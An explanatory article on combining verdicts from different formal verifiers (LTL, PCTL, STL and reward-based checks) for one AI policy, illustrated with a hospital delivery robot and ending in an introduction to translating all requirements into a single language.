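# Combining results from different verifiers when stakeholders use different specification logics

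## One policy, several requirements and the tools that check them

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a written requirement. Chip makers have relied on it for decades, and researchers now also apply it to AI systems. They usually check a policy, which is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. The requirement is written as a formula in a specification logic, a formal language with rules (its semantics) that determine when a formula is true. A verifier is a tool that checks whether the policy satisfies the formula.

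An AI system that works among people usually has to satisfy several parties with different requirements. For example, a hospital might want a robot to carry medicines between wards. The nurses want it to stop when an alarm goes off, the hospital's insurer wants few collisions and few failed deliveries, a safety engineer wants it to keep its distance from people, and the finance office wants it to stay within an energy budget. Each requirement has a logic that suits it, and each logic has its own verifiers, so the hospital may end up with four verdicts from four tools. A verdict here includes the tool's answer and the model, semantics and assumptions used to reach it.

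The hospital also needs the joint claim that one policy in one world meets all the requirements at once. Whether the verdicts support that claim is a separate question from whether each verdict is correct.

### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose that developers instead equip a system with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An appendix defines these components formally as follows.

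- A policy takes the history of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number for one specification.

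The guarantee holds when the verifier's result falls within a range that people have agreed to permit. A yes-or-no requirement fits this scheme, with 1 for met and 0 for not met. A limit on energy use also fits, even though energy has no upper bound, because the policy either stays within the limit or does not.

The world model returns a set of distributions so that modellers can list possibilities without assigning them probabilities. If they know the odds, the set has only one member. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can hold a set of possible behaviours for each person, with the verifier checking the specification against every one of them. The robot's world model needs this feature because nobody can put a probability on what each person in a hospital corridor will do next.

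The appendix also ties each verifier to a single specification. The paper's main definition allows a set of specifications, but the appendix gives no rule for combining the results of several verifiers. This gap matters because Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to help parties who distrust one another coordinate, much as the ability to check each other's nuclear activities helped states ratify arms treaties. That works well if all the parties audit the same specification. But if the insurer holds a certificate for its formula and the nurses hold one for theirs, each party can be satisfied about its own concern even though nobody has established the joint claim.

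ARIA, the British research funding agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs a programme along these lines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. The original 2024 thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who directs the programme, now thinks such a consensus is unlikely to come in time, and the programme has moved £18 million from training machine-learning models to mathematical tools, including a common foundation for many modelling languages.

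The new thesis involves stakeholders at two points. One strand of work is meant to help people state their goals and requirements, including when several parties each hold part of the knowledge. Another deals with how groups should deliberate over acceptable risk, and with bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when information about those preferences is incomplete. This work comes before the verdicts are combined and does not replace that step. For example, bargaining might get everyone to accept a contact probability of 0.01, but somebody still has to show that the policy achieves it along with everything else the parties agreed on.

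### Why the parties write in different logics

Stakeholders have good reasons to use different specification languages, although a single language would be simpler and some have been proposed. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) surveys how engineers write requirements for vehicles, aircraft and robots, which differ in kind. Rules of conduct often have the form "whenever P happens, Q follows", which temporal logic captures in a short formula. However, linear temporal logic describes a world that moves in steps between separate states, so it applies to a physical machine only through a simplified, discrete model. Safe distances and deadlines need real numbers and real time. Aviation authorities often express safety in terms of probability, with fatality rates measured per 100,000 flight hours.

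A finance office's cost requirement suits a reward function, a number that the system collects as it acts. Much of the AI safety literature expresses what a system should do in this way, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that reward functions typically cannot express the properties that probabilistic temporal logics can. Their example of a specification for a self-driving car is a "rulebook", which has an ordering of its rules and lets each rule use whatever formalism suits it, such as a cost function, a temporal formula or a bound on a probability. The joint claim is stricter than a rulebook because it doesn't rank the requirements and is false if any one of them is broken.

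### The robot and its two environments

Verifiers work on a model, and two kinds recur throughout the subject. A Markov chain consists of states and, for each state, one probability distribution over the next state. In a Markov decision process, some states offer a choice of actions, each with its own distribution. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define such a process by its states, an initial state, its actions, the transition probabilities, a set of basic terms and a labelling. The labelling determines in which states a basic term such as "contact" is true, so much of a formula's meaning depends on it. One modeller may label a state "contact" when the robot's bumper registers a touch, and another when a camera puts the distance to a person at zero, but the formulas that use the word will look identical.

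A run is one possible course of events in the model. It can be finite or infinite. For example, a robot that gets stuck has an infinite run that keeps repeating the same state.

The modeller decides who makes the choices in a Markov decision process. According to the manual of PRISM, a widely used tool for checking probabilistic models, the choices can represent either decisions that someone wants to optimise or an unknown environment. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, they belong to the player of a children's board game about picking fruit, and the tool searches for the best way to play. In the hospital model, the robot's policy is already fixed, so only the environment's choices remain. An environment strategy is one way of settling them, and fixing it turns the model into a Markov chain in which every event of interest has a definite probability.

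The board game shows how much it matters to fix the policy first. The policy most likely to win picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, whereas a policy that aims at cherries does so with probability 0.91. Someone who asked the tool for the highest achievable probability of picking all the cherries would get 0.91, which is correct but belongs to a different policy from the one most likely to win.

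Suppose now that the robot's world model leaves open which of two strategies the environment follows. Under environment strategy A, staff keep walking through the corridor. The robot always delivers, but it touches someone with probability 0.05. Under environment strategy B, staff keep away from the robot but may leave a bed in its path. The robot never touches anyone, and it delivers with probability 0.9. Otherwise it gets stuck forever. On every run, under either strategy, the robot uses 10 units of energy before it delivers or gets stuck, and none afterwards.

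| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of contact | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability of delivery | 1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of being stuck for ever | 0 | 0.1 |
| Energy used on each run | 10 | 10 |

The model gives no probabilities for A and B themselves, so averaging the columns and reporting a contact probability of 0.025 would be a mistake. That figure requires A and B to be equally likely, which the modellers chose not to assume.

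### The nurses' rule in LTL

The nurses require the robot to stand still at the step after any alarm. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is designed for rules like this. Its formulas combine basic terms using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", along with operators that refer to later points on a run. Each formula is true or false at a given position i of a run.

- A basic term holds at i if the labelling makes it true in the state at i.
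- X φ ("next φ") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at i if φ holds at i or some later position.
- G φ ("always φ") holds at i if φ holds at i and every later position.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at i if ψ holds at i or at some later position and φ holds at every position from i until then.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position, and a model satisfies it if every run from the initial state does. The nurses' requirement is

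G (alarm → X stopped).

The usual tool is a model checker such as NuSMV or Spin. *Model Checking* (2003), a tutorial from the ICAPS conference on automated planning, explains that a model checker explores the model exhaustively and returns either yes, or no with a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the formula. A yes on the nurses' formula means that no run of the model, under A or under B, has an alarm followed by a step at which the robot is moving. The checker does not take probability into account, so it returns no even if the chance of a violation is one in a billion.

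LTL formulas normally concern infinite behaviour. The manual of Maude, a programming language with its own LTL checker, separates safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). The nurses' rule is a safety property, so one bad step refutes it. "F delivered" would be a liveness property, which no finite part of a run can refute because a robot that has not delivered yet might still do so. It is false only if the robot stays stuck forever, and strategy B contains such a run.

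### The insurer's limits in PCTL

An insurer can live with rare mishaps if it knows how rare they are. Its requirement is a contact probability of at most 0.01 and a delivery probability of at least 0.99. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, has an operator P for this purpose. Its grammar, which *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) sets out compactly, has two layers. Path formulas describe runs and consist of a single temporal operator: next, until, or until within t steps. ("Eventually φ" is an until with nothing required in the meantime.) State formulas describe states. They combine basic terms with "not" and "and", and they may contain P with a numerical bound and a path formula. The formula P≤b (ψ) is true in a state if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most b. The insurer writes

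P≤0.01 (F contact) ∧ P≥0.99 (F delivered).

PRISM and Storm both check formulas of this kind. In a Markov chain each probability is a single number, but in a model with open choices it can depend on how those choices are made. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, the bound must then hold for every way of making them, so the tool compares an upper bound with the highest probability under any strategy and a lower bound with the lowest. Under this rule the robot misses both limits, the contact limit because of A (0.05) and the delivery limit because of B (0.9).

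PRISM has another type of query for several objectives at once, with a different default meaning. It checks whether some single strategy achieves them all. This suits a designer who controls the choices and is still looking for a policy. It is much less suitable when the environment determines the choices, since the hospital cannot make the corridor behave like B. Two PRISM outputs can therefore contain the same numerical bounds and mean different things, so a verdict is incomplete unless it states which query the user ran.

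### The safety engineer's distance in STL

The safety engineer requires that the distance to people stays above 0.5 metres for 60 seconds. Steps and labels are too coarse to express this. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works on signals, functions that give a real-valued quantity, such as distance or speed, at each moment. Its simplest formulas compare a signal with a threshold. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and" and "or" and the operators F, G and U, each of which now has a time window. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) counts the window from the present moment t. The truth conditions below use that convention.

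- F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every moment between t + a and t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at t if ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from the start of the window up to that moment.

With d for the distance in metres to the nearest person, the engineer's requirement is

G[a,b] (d > 0.5), where a = 0 and b = 60 seconds.

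STL has a second semantics, called robustness, that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. The value is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the rules for calculating it. For a threshold, the size of the value is the signal's distance from the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the lowest value in its time window. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the robustness is 0.3 if the robot's closest approach in the 60 seconds is 0.8 metres, and −0.1 if it is 0.4 metres.

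The engineer also needs a different kind of model. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats the model as a simulator that takes an initial state and an input signal and produces an output signal. Here, the input signal is the movements of people in the corridor, and the output signal is the distance over time. One cannot get the distance at second 37 from the table above, so the engineer and the insurer are likely to work with different mathematical models of the same robot in the same corridor.

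### The finance office's budget

The finance office requires that the expected energy until delivery be at most 12 units. To state this, a modeller attaches numbers to states or transitions and adds them up along a run. The literature calls these numbers rewards even when they are costs; PRISM's *Costs and rewards* gives expected energy consumption as an example. The expected total is the average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. In PRISM's notation, with R for the expected reward, the requirement reads

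R≤12 (F delivered).

PRISM and Storm handle these bounds too. Under A, the robot always delivers and uses 10 units, which is below 12. Under B, one run in ten never reaches a delivery, so "energy until delivery" needs a definition for runs without one. PRISM treats the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. The developers explain in PRISM's FAQ that this was a design choice. A run that never reaches its goal often collects reward forever, as it always does when the reward is elapsed time.

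That reasoning does not fit the stuck robot, which uses no more energy. Inria's *Reward estimation for MDPs*, the documentation for Plasma Lab, describes another rule, under which a run that misses the target still contributes whatever it had accumulated by its last state. The expected energy under B is then 10. PRISM would also give 10 if the finance office asked for the total reward over the whole run without mentioning delivery. The robot therefore either exceeds the budget without limit or stays well within it, depending on a convention that the phrase "expected energy until delivery" does not specify. Neither tool has made an error. An accountant who worries only about the electricity bill wants 10, while one who thinks a trip without a delivery should never count as low-energy has reason to prefer PRISM's rule.

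### Proving a requirement and failing to break it

Sogokon and colleagues observe that STL began as a language for monitoring signals, not for verifying systems. The best-known STL tools reflect that history. Breach and S-TaLiRo perform falsification, a search for an initial state and an input signal whose simulated outcome violates the formula. Robustness guides the search. The tool simulates the robot with one pattern of movement in the corridor, computes the robustness, then changes the pattern to try to lower it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that robustness as a function of the input is in general neither smooth nor convex, so the tools rely on heuristic optimisation, which may settle in a region where robustness is low but still positive and miss a violation elsewhere.

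A violation that the search finds is solid evidence, because anyone can rerun the simulation with the same input and watch the distance drop below half a metre. But a search that finds no violation does not prove that the requirement holds. If 10,000 simulations give a lowest robustness of 0.07, the engineer knows that the robot stayed clear of people in those 10,000 cases and can reasonably feel somewhat reassured, but the requirement covers every movement of people that the model permits, and there are infinitely many. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish formal verification, which can find failures or prove that none exist, from black-box methods, which only sample a system's behaviour.

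A tool is sound if it never reports a requirement as met when it is not. A falsifier meets this standard only if its users don't take "no violation found" to mean "requirement met". On the 0 to 10 scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use to rank verifiers, a falsifier fits the description of level 4, an automated tool that feeds a system test inputs and adapts them to fool it. Level 9 covers sound bounds on the probability of failure, including formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

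The weakness comes from the method, not from STL. The engineer's formula covers a limited time, and reachability analysis can sometimes prove such properties. Sogokon and colleagues name SpaceEx and Flow* as tools of this type. These tools compute a set that is larger than the set of states a continuous system will reach but contains all of them, because computing the exact set is not possible in practice. If the distance stays above 0.5 metres everywhere in the larger set, the model meets the requirement. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the robot may never reach the states that violate the requirement.

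Methods for checking probabilistic requirements are similarly divided. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes probabilistic model checking, which runs a numerical algorithm over the complete state space, from statistical model checking, which simulates random runs and analyses the sample. Ten thousand random runs of the robot under strategy A would include about 500 with a contact, which is ample evidence that A exceeds the insurer's limit. However, someone must choose A before sampling can start, because the model assigns no probabilities to the choice between A and B. The resulting estimate applies only to the chosen strategy.

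Suppose the hospital receives a favourable report from each party's tool. The nurses' report covers every run of a discrete model. The insurer's gives two probabilities, each holding for some environment strategy or for all. The safety engineer's may be a proof about a continuous model or only a search that found no violation, and the finance office's depends on a convention about deliveries that never happen. Even if every report is correct, the claim that the robot meets all four requirements at once can be false, for instance because two of the reports rest on different environment strategies. What must be true of the policy, the models, the semantics and the tools before the hospital may draw that conclusion?

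## How two correct verdicts can give a false joint claim

### When the hospital can simply join the verdicts

The hospital needs no further argument when all its verdicts concern the same model, use the same labelling, rest on the same assumptions and hold for every environment strategy. To see why, take any strategy that the model permits. The nurses' rule holds under it, because the nurses' verdict covers every strategy. The insurer's limits and the finance office's budget hold under it for the same reason. All the requirements therefore hold together under that strategy, and the argument works equally well for any other. With σ for an environment strategy and φ and ψ for two requirements,

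(for every σ, φ) and (for every σ, ψ) is equivalent to: for every σ, (φ and ψ).

The logics do not have to match. An LTL formula and a PCTL formula need different algorithms, but each is either true or false of a given model under a given strategy, and the two facts are compatible whatever notation people used. Mossakowski, Maeder and Lüttich take a similar view in *The Heterogeneous Tool Set*. Their software handles specifications written in several logics, and they argue that one cannot in general expect to relate two formalisms by translating axioms from one into the other. The formalisms are linked through the models they describe.

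Checking requirements separately can also save a lot of work. Andriushchenko and colleagues recall that, about a decade before their report, the best methods in PRISM turned one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states. Two such requirements joined by "and" produced more than 10,000 states, and the computation for three would not finish within a week. Newer translations scale far better, but splitting a large conjunction is still tempting. Splitting is harmless for requirements that must hold on every run under every strategy.

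Probabilities need more care, because the joint claim is about requirements and a reader may take it to be about individual trips. Imagine a better robot that, under every strategy, delivers with probability exactly 0.99 and touches someone with probability exactly 0.01. It meets both of the insurer's limits. Yet the probability of a trip with a delivery and no contact may be only 0.98, since the failed trips and the trips with a contact may be different ones. An insurer that wants 0.99 for clean trips has to ask for it in one formula:

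P≥0.99 (F delivered ∧ G ¬contact).

With two temporal operators inside P, this goes beyond PCTL, but PRISM accepts LTL formulas there.

Whether the engineer's continuous model and the insurer's discrete one describe the same robot needs a separate argument, and so does the size of the numerical or statistical error in a tool's figure. In the examples that follow, the joint claim fails even though there is only one model and the figures are exact.

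### Verdicts that hold for different strategies

Suppose two analysts each check half of the insurer's requirement. The first uses PRISM to compute the highest probability of delivery, Pmax=? [F delivered], and gets 1. The second uses Storm to compute the lowest probability of contact and gets 0. They correctly conclude that, in the model, the probability of delivery can reach 0.99 and the probability of contact can stay below 0.01. But the claim that the robot meets both limits together is false. The 1 comes from strategy A, in which staff keep walking through the corridor, and the 0 comes from strategy B, in which they keep away.

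An environment might also choose between A and B at random, so it is worth checking whether some mixture meets both limits. If it follows A with probability p and B otherwise, then

- the probability of delivery is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p, and
- the probability of contact is p × 0.05 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.05p.

The delivery limit requires p to be at least 0.9, and the contact limit requires p to be at most 0.2, so no value of p satisfies both. At p = 0.9 the contact probability is 0.045, more than four times the limit, and at p = 0.2 the delivery probability is only 0.92.

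The analysts should have asked for the lowest probability of delivery and the highest probability of contact, which PRISM computes by default when a formula contains a bound. The correct queries differ from theirs only in the use of "max" and "min".

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) studies when a single strategy can meet several probability bounds. Its introductory example has two goals and three actions. The first action reaches the first goal with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. The second action reaches the second goal with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. Checking each goal separately would correctly show that 0.6 is attainable for the first and 0.8 for the second, but no strategy attains both. Tossing a fair coin between the first two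 actions gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The third action is better for both goals, but a search for the best strategy for either goal alone would never select it.

Cost is a poor excuse for not checking the bounds together. The algorithm that Etessami and colleagues give decides whether a combination is achievable in time polynomial in the size of the model, although the strategy it finds may need both randomisation and a memory of earlier events. Andriushchenko and colleagues list five tools that answer such questions, including PRISM and Storm. For the robot, the query

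multi(P>=0.99 [F delivered], P<=0.01 [F contact])

returns false. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* also describes a numerical version, in which the user fixes one bound and asks for the best value of the other quantity. With delivery fixed at 0.99 or more, the lowest possible contact probability is the 0.045 calculated above.

Even a "true" result from this query would not be enough for the hospital. If the insurer relaxed its contact limit to 0.05, strategy A would meet both bounds and the query would return true, but the corridor may still follow strategy B, under which one delivery in ten fails.

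Some combinations are sound. If the nurses' rule holds for every strategy and delivery is certain under strategy A, then under A the robot obeys the nurses and always delivers. Two verdicts that each hold for some strategy can also be combined if they hold for the same one, but a verdict of only "yes, achievable" doesn't show which strategy it holds for.

Moving both requirements into a single logic would not remove the problem. *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2013) defines rPATL, the logic behind the PRISM-games tool. It describes games between several players, and each formula names the group trying to bring something about. One example formula states that nodes 1 and 2 of a network can collaborate so that a protocol finishes within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do. The notation shows who is choosing,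 whereas a reader of PRISM formulas has to know the default. However, rPATL evaluates the two sides of an "and" separately. The formula "the environment can bring delivery to 0.99, and the environment can keep contact to 0.01" is therefore true of the robot, because A makes one half true and B makes the other half true. To express what the hospital wants, the insurer should name no players. An empty group makes no choices, so the bound has to hold whatever the environment does.

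### Every run, or probability one

LTL verdicts cover every run. A probabilistic tool may report that something happens with probability 1, which sounds equivalent but is weaker. Suppose the robot has to pass through a door and keeps trying an opener that works with probability 0.5 each time. The door is still shut after n tries with probability 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so it eventually opens with probability 1. But the model also contains a run, with probability 0, on which the opener fails every time. An LTL checker therefore reports that "F open" fails and returns this run as the counterexample. In PRISM, A [F "open"] covers all paths and is false here, while P>=1 [F "open"] covers only the probability and is true.

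Now suppose an LTL checker proves that, on every run, an open door leads to a delivery. Together with the probabilistic verdict on the door, this shows that the robot delivers with probability 1. It does not show that every run contains a delivery, and that joint claim would be false even though both verdicts are correct. A result that holds on every run also holds with probability 1 under every strategy, but the reverse is not true, so the joint claim has to keep the weaker wording, "with probability 1".

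For safety properties in a finite model, the difference disappears. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) states that a run that violates a safety formula has a finite "bad prefix", an initial stretch that no continuation can repair. Under a strategy that makes the same choices, the probability of this prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. So if the nurses' rule holds with probability 1 under every strategy, it holds on every run.

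The gap does exist for liveness properties such as delivery, but an insurer can reasonably ignore an event of probability 0. It should look more closely at how the 0 was obtained. Suppose the opener wears out, so that it works with probability 1/4 at the first try, 1/16 at the second, 1/64 at the third and so on. The door then stays shut forever with probability about 0.69. The LTL verdict on "F open" is the same for both openers, since it depends only on which events are possible. The probabilistic verdict depends on the estimated probabilities in the model.

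### Recordings that end

Standard LTL is defined over infinite runs, but a monitor in a real corridor has only finite recordings, and simulations also end. A tool that evaluates formulas on finite runs needs a rule for what happens when a run ends. The usual finite version, LTLf, comes from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

A recording has three steps: quiet, quiet, alarm. The nurses require the robot to stand still at the step after an alarm, but the recording ends at the alarm. *LeanLTL* (2025) gives two standard options, "strong next", which is false at the last step of a finite run, and "weak next", which is true there. The recording therefore breaks the nurses' rule under strong next and passes under weak next. The two operators are equivalent on infinite runs, so the nurses had no reason to choose between them when they wrote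 the rule. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) uses a plain X in LTLf for strong next. Anyone who copies the nurses' formula unchanged into a tool with that notation will get a failure for this recording.

A different convention extends the recording by repeating its last state for ever. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, describe it as a common approach in automated planning. Under this convention, the recording passes if the robot was already standing still when the alarm went off, but fails if it was moving, because the robot is then treated as moving for ever after. Similarly, when a state in a model has no successor, PRISM by default adds a loop from the state to itself and prints a warning, because the missing successor may be a modelling error.

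The meaning of "eventually" varies as well. LTLf requires the event to happen before the recording ends. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) uses a more lenient semantics, which also accepts a recording that could still continue into a run that satisfies the formula. This is useful for reasoning about what a component did before it stopped, when it may stop at any moment. But any recording could still continue into a delivery, so "F delivered" always passes, even if the robot has spent an hour behind a bed. If another tool correctly reports that the same recording contains no contact, the two verdicts together seem to show that the robot delivered without touching anyone, even though it never arrived.

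Some laws of LTL also fail on finite runs. For example, "not next a" and "next not a" are equivalent on infinite runs, but at the last step of a finite run, with strong next, the first is true and the second is false. A tool that simplifies formulas with the infinite-run law before it evaluates a finite recording can therefore change the verdict. The meaning of "always eventually at the charger" also changes, from the robot repeatedly going back to the charger on an infinite run to the robot only having to be there in the last state of a finite one.

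Experts make these mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues surveyed people at a 2023 symposium on finite-run logics for AI, which was attended by leading researchers in the area and possibly some of their colleagues. Among the 24 respondents, about a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong (32 responses), as were about a fifth of their answers on whether an equation holds in LTLf. The sample is small and the organisers allowed only 15 minutes on the day, but a hospital's contractors probably wouldn't do much better. Differences in notation add to the problem. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposed a common grammar because finite-run logics had no standard syntax and the differences between tools made them hard to use together.

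For the recording that ends on an alarm, the most informative verdict would be "undecided". The recording has no bad prefix, because the robot may still stop, but nothing in it guarantees that the robot will. A tool that has to return yes or no cannot report this, so the person combining the verdicts needs to know which of the two it returns in undecided cases.

### Counting the energy of failed deliveries

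Under strategy B, the expected energy until delivery is infinite by PRISM's rule and 10 if a stuck run counts as the energy it has used. Chen and colleagues include both rules in rPATL and add a third, which counts a run that never reaches its target as zero. The robot delivers with probability 0.9 and uses 10 units on every run, so the third rule gives an expected energy of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

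| Rule for runs that never deliver | Energy counted for a stuck run | Expected energy under B |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Accumulated | 10 | 10 |
| Zero | 0 | 9 |

Chen and colleagues suggest the accumulated total for resource consumption, which is the finance office's concern. They suggest the zero rule for rewards that a designer uses as an incentive and wants to maximise, because it does not favour runs that never end.

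The zero rule would be a bad choice for an upper limit on resource use, because every failure lowers the expected total. With a limit of 9.5 units, the robot would pass under B even though it uses 10 units on every run. A robot that always got stuck would have an expected energy use of zero. All three rules remain in use, and *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) again lists them as options in its reward operator.

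The finance office's tool uses the accumulated rule and correctly reports an expected energy of 10. The head of logistics, who knows PRISM, reads in its documentation that the maximum expected reward is finite only if the minimum probability of reaching the target is 1, which is correct under PRISM's own rule. She combines the two results and concludes that the robot is certain to deliver, but under B it fails to deliver on one trip in ten. Her conclusion is false because the two results rely on different definitions of the same phrase.

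Smaller differences can also move a result across a limit. Suppose that unloading the medicines takes 3 units of energy, and the modeller assigns these units to the state "delivered". According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, the tool leaves out the target state's energy when it computes the energy until delivery, so under A the answer is 10. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) includes the target state in the sum, which gives 13. The budget of 12 lies between the two. If the finance office instead uses PRISM to compute the total reward over the whole run, and the model keeps the robot in "delivered" forever, the tool adds 3 units at every step and the total is infinite.

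### Labels and defaults

Suppose one verifier proves that a robot always stops at the step after a contact, where "contact" means that the bumper registers a touch. Another proves that any robot that stops at the step after a contact will never hit a person at speed, where "contact" means that a person comes within 0.5 metres. Both proofs are correct, but someone who combines them will wrongly conclude that the robot never hits anyone at speed. The robot can drive through the last half metre without slowing down and stop only after the collision.

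Sometimes one label can safely replace another. Every touch is also an approach within 0.5 metres, so a proof that the probability of an approach is at most 0.01 also proves that limit for a touch. But a limit on the probability of a touch doesn't give a useful upper limit for an approach. Under A, the robot touches someone with probability 0.05, and the probability of an approach could be anything from 0.05 to 1.

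Two parties can submit the same model and the same formula to PRISM and still check different requirements, because a formula can use labels from either the model or the user's own properties file. Even basic mathematical symbols cause this problem. Mossakowski and colleagues give the example of a symbol for the natural numbers, which may or may not include zero, and point out that "and" has different semantics in the proof systems Isabelle/HOL and PVS. Their software tracks which theory each symbol belongs to.

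Tool defaults can have a similar effect. A PRISM model may define several reward structures, such as time and energy, and if a formula does not name one, PRISM uses the first in the file. If the modeller listed time before energy, R≤12 (F delivered) checks whether the expected delivery time is at most 12 minutes. Versions of PRISM also differ in which states they check. Current versions report whether a property holds in the model's initial state, whereas older versions reported whether it held in all states. A model of an acceptable robot may include a rarely reached state in which the robot is about to bump into someone. The contact limit fails in that state, so the older version would return false and the current one true.

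Two analysts may also check a model with different parameter values. Andriushchenko and colleagues treat a basic verification problem as a model, a value for each of its parameters and a property. If the number of staff in the corridor is a parameter, one analyst may have checked the contact property with two staff and another the delivery property with ten.

### Assumptions that leave nothing to check

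Many verdicts hold only under an assumption about the surroundings, and a joint claim depends on the assumptions of every verdict in it. Suppose the contact verdict assumes that staff keep away from the robot, while the delivery verdict assumes that they keep walking through the corridor. Each verdict is correct. The joint claim is that if staff keep away and also keep walking through, the robot delivers and touches nobody. No corridor can satisfy both conditions, so the claim is vacuously true, meaning it would hold for any robot, including an unsafe one. The contradiction is easy to spot in plain English but would be much harder to spot in two long lists of formulas from different contractors.

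A single verdict can also be vacuous. If the nurses' model leaves out the alarm, G (alarm → X stopped) is true however the robot behaves. An analyst can detect this by checking whether the relevant situation can arise. In PRISM, E [F "alarm"] checks whether some path reaches an alarm, and the tool produces such a path if one exists. To check the assumptions, the analyst can have the verifier try to prove a contradiction, such as "false", from the combined list. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict one another and the joint claim is vacuous.

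Fairness assumptions often cause trouble. They exclude runs in which something that should eventually happen never does. For instance, an analyst may assume that if the robot keeps trying the door, it eventually opens. LTL checkers often need such assumptions because they have no probabilities with which to rule out endless failure. If each try has a constant 0.5 chance of opening the door, the assumption excludes a run of probability 0, and the LTL verdict then agrees with the probabilistic one.

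Suppose the analyst also assumes that somebody eventually moves any bed that blocks the robot. This excludes all the runs under B on which the robot gets stuck forever, though it sounds as mild as the assumption about the door. The LTL checker correctly reports that the robot delivers on every remaining run. If the hospital combines this with the correct verdict that B involves no contact, it may conclude that under B the robot always delivers and never touches anyone. That would be false, because the excluded runs have a total probability of 0.1. Before relying on a fairness assumption, the hospital should therefore find out how probable it is under each strategy. The door assumption has probability 1, but the bed assumption has a probability of only 0.9 under B.

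Two verdicts may also each assume what the other establishes, and such circular reasoning is sound only under additional conditions.

### What each verdict must record

Existing tools already supply parts of a usable record. Mossakowski and colleagues expect a prover to report at least which axioms it used. Chatterjee and colleagues produce certificates for results about Markov decision processes, and where other evidence is insufficient, a certificate implicitly includes a strategy that achieves the stated value. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, adopted JANI for its benchmarks, a shared file format that lets several probabilistic tools read the same model. None of these covers every problem described above. Before the hospital combines two verdicts, each should come with the following information, and somebody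 should either confirm that the entries match or prove that the difference is harmless.

- The version of the policy and of the model, the value of every parameter and the starting state.
- The definition of every basic term and every cost, such as "contact: a person within 0.5 metres".
- The formula and the semantics that the tool applied to it. This includes whether runs are infinite or may end, which "next" applies at the last step, and what a run that never reaches its target contributes to an expected cost.
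- Whether the result holds for every environment strategy or only for some. If only for some, the record should include a strategy that achieves it.
- Whether the result covers every run or is a statement about probability.
- All assumptions, including fairness, with at least one run that satisfies them together and, where the model has probabilities, the probability of the runs they exclude.
- The tool, its version and settings, and the kind of answer it gave: a proof, a number with a margin of error, or a search that found no violation.

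## Translating every requirement into one language

Much of this record-keeping would be unnecessary if the hospital translated all its requirements into one formal language and checked them against one model. The requirements would then share one definition of "contact", one rule for runs that end and one set of environment strategies. Computer scientists have defended the idea for more than thirty years, and ARIA is now funding an ambitious version of it.

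### Conjunction as composition

In *Conjunction as Composition* (1993), Zave and Jackson asked how to combine partial system descriptions written in different languages. They proposed to keep the languages, because each expresses some properties concisely and makes some kinds of analysis easy, and to give all of them semantics in a single domain.

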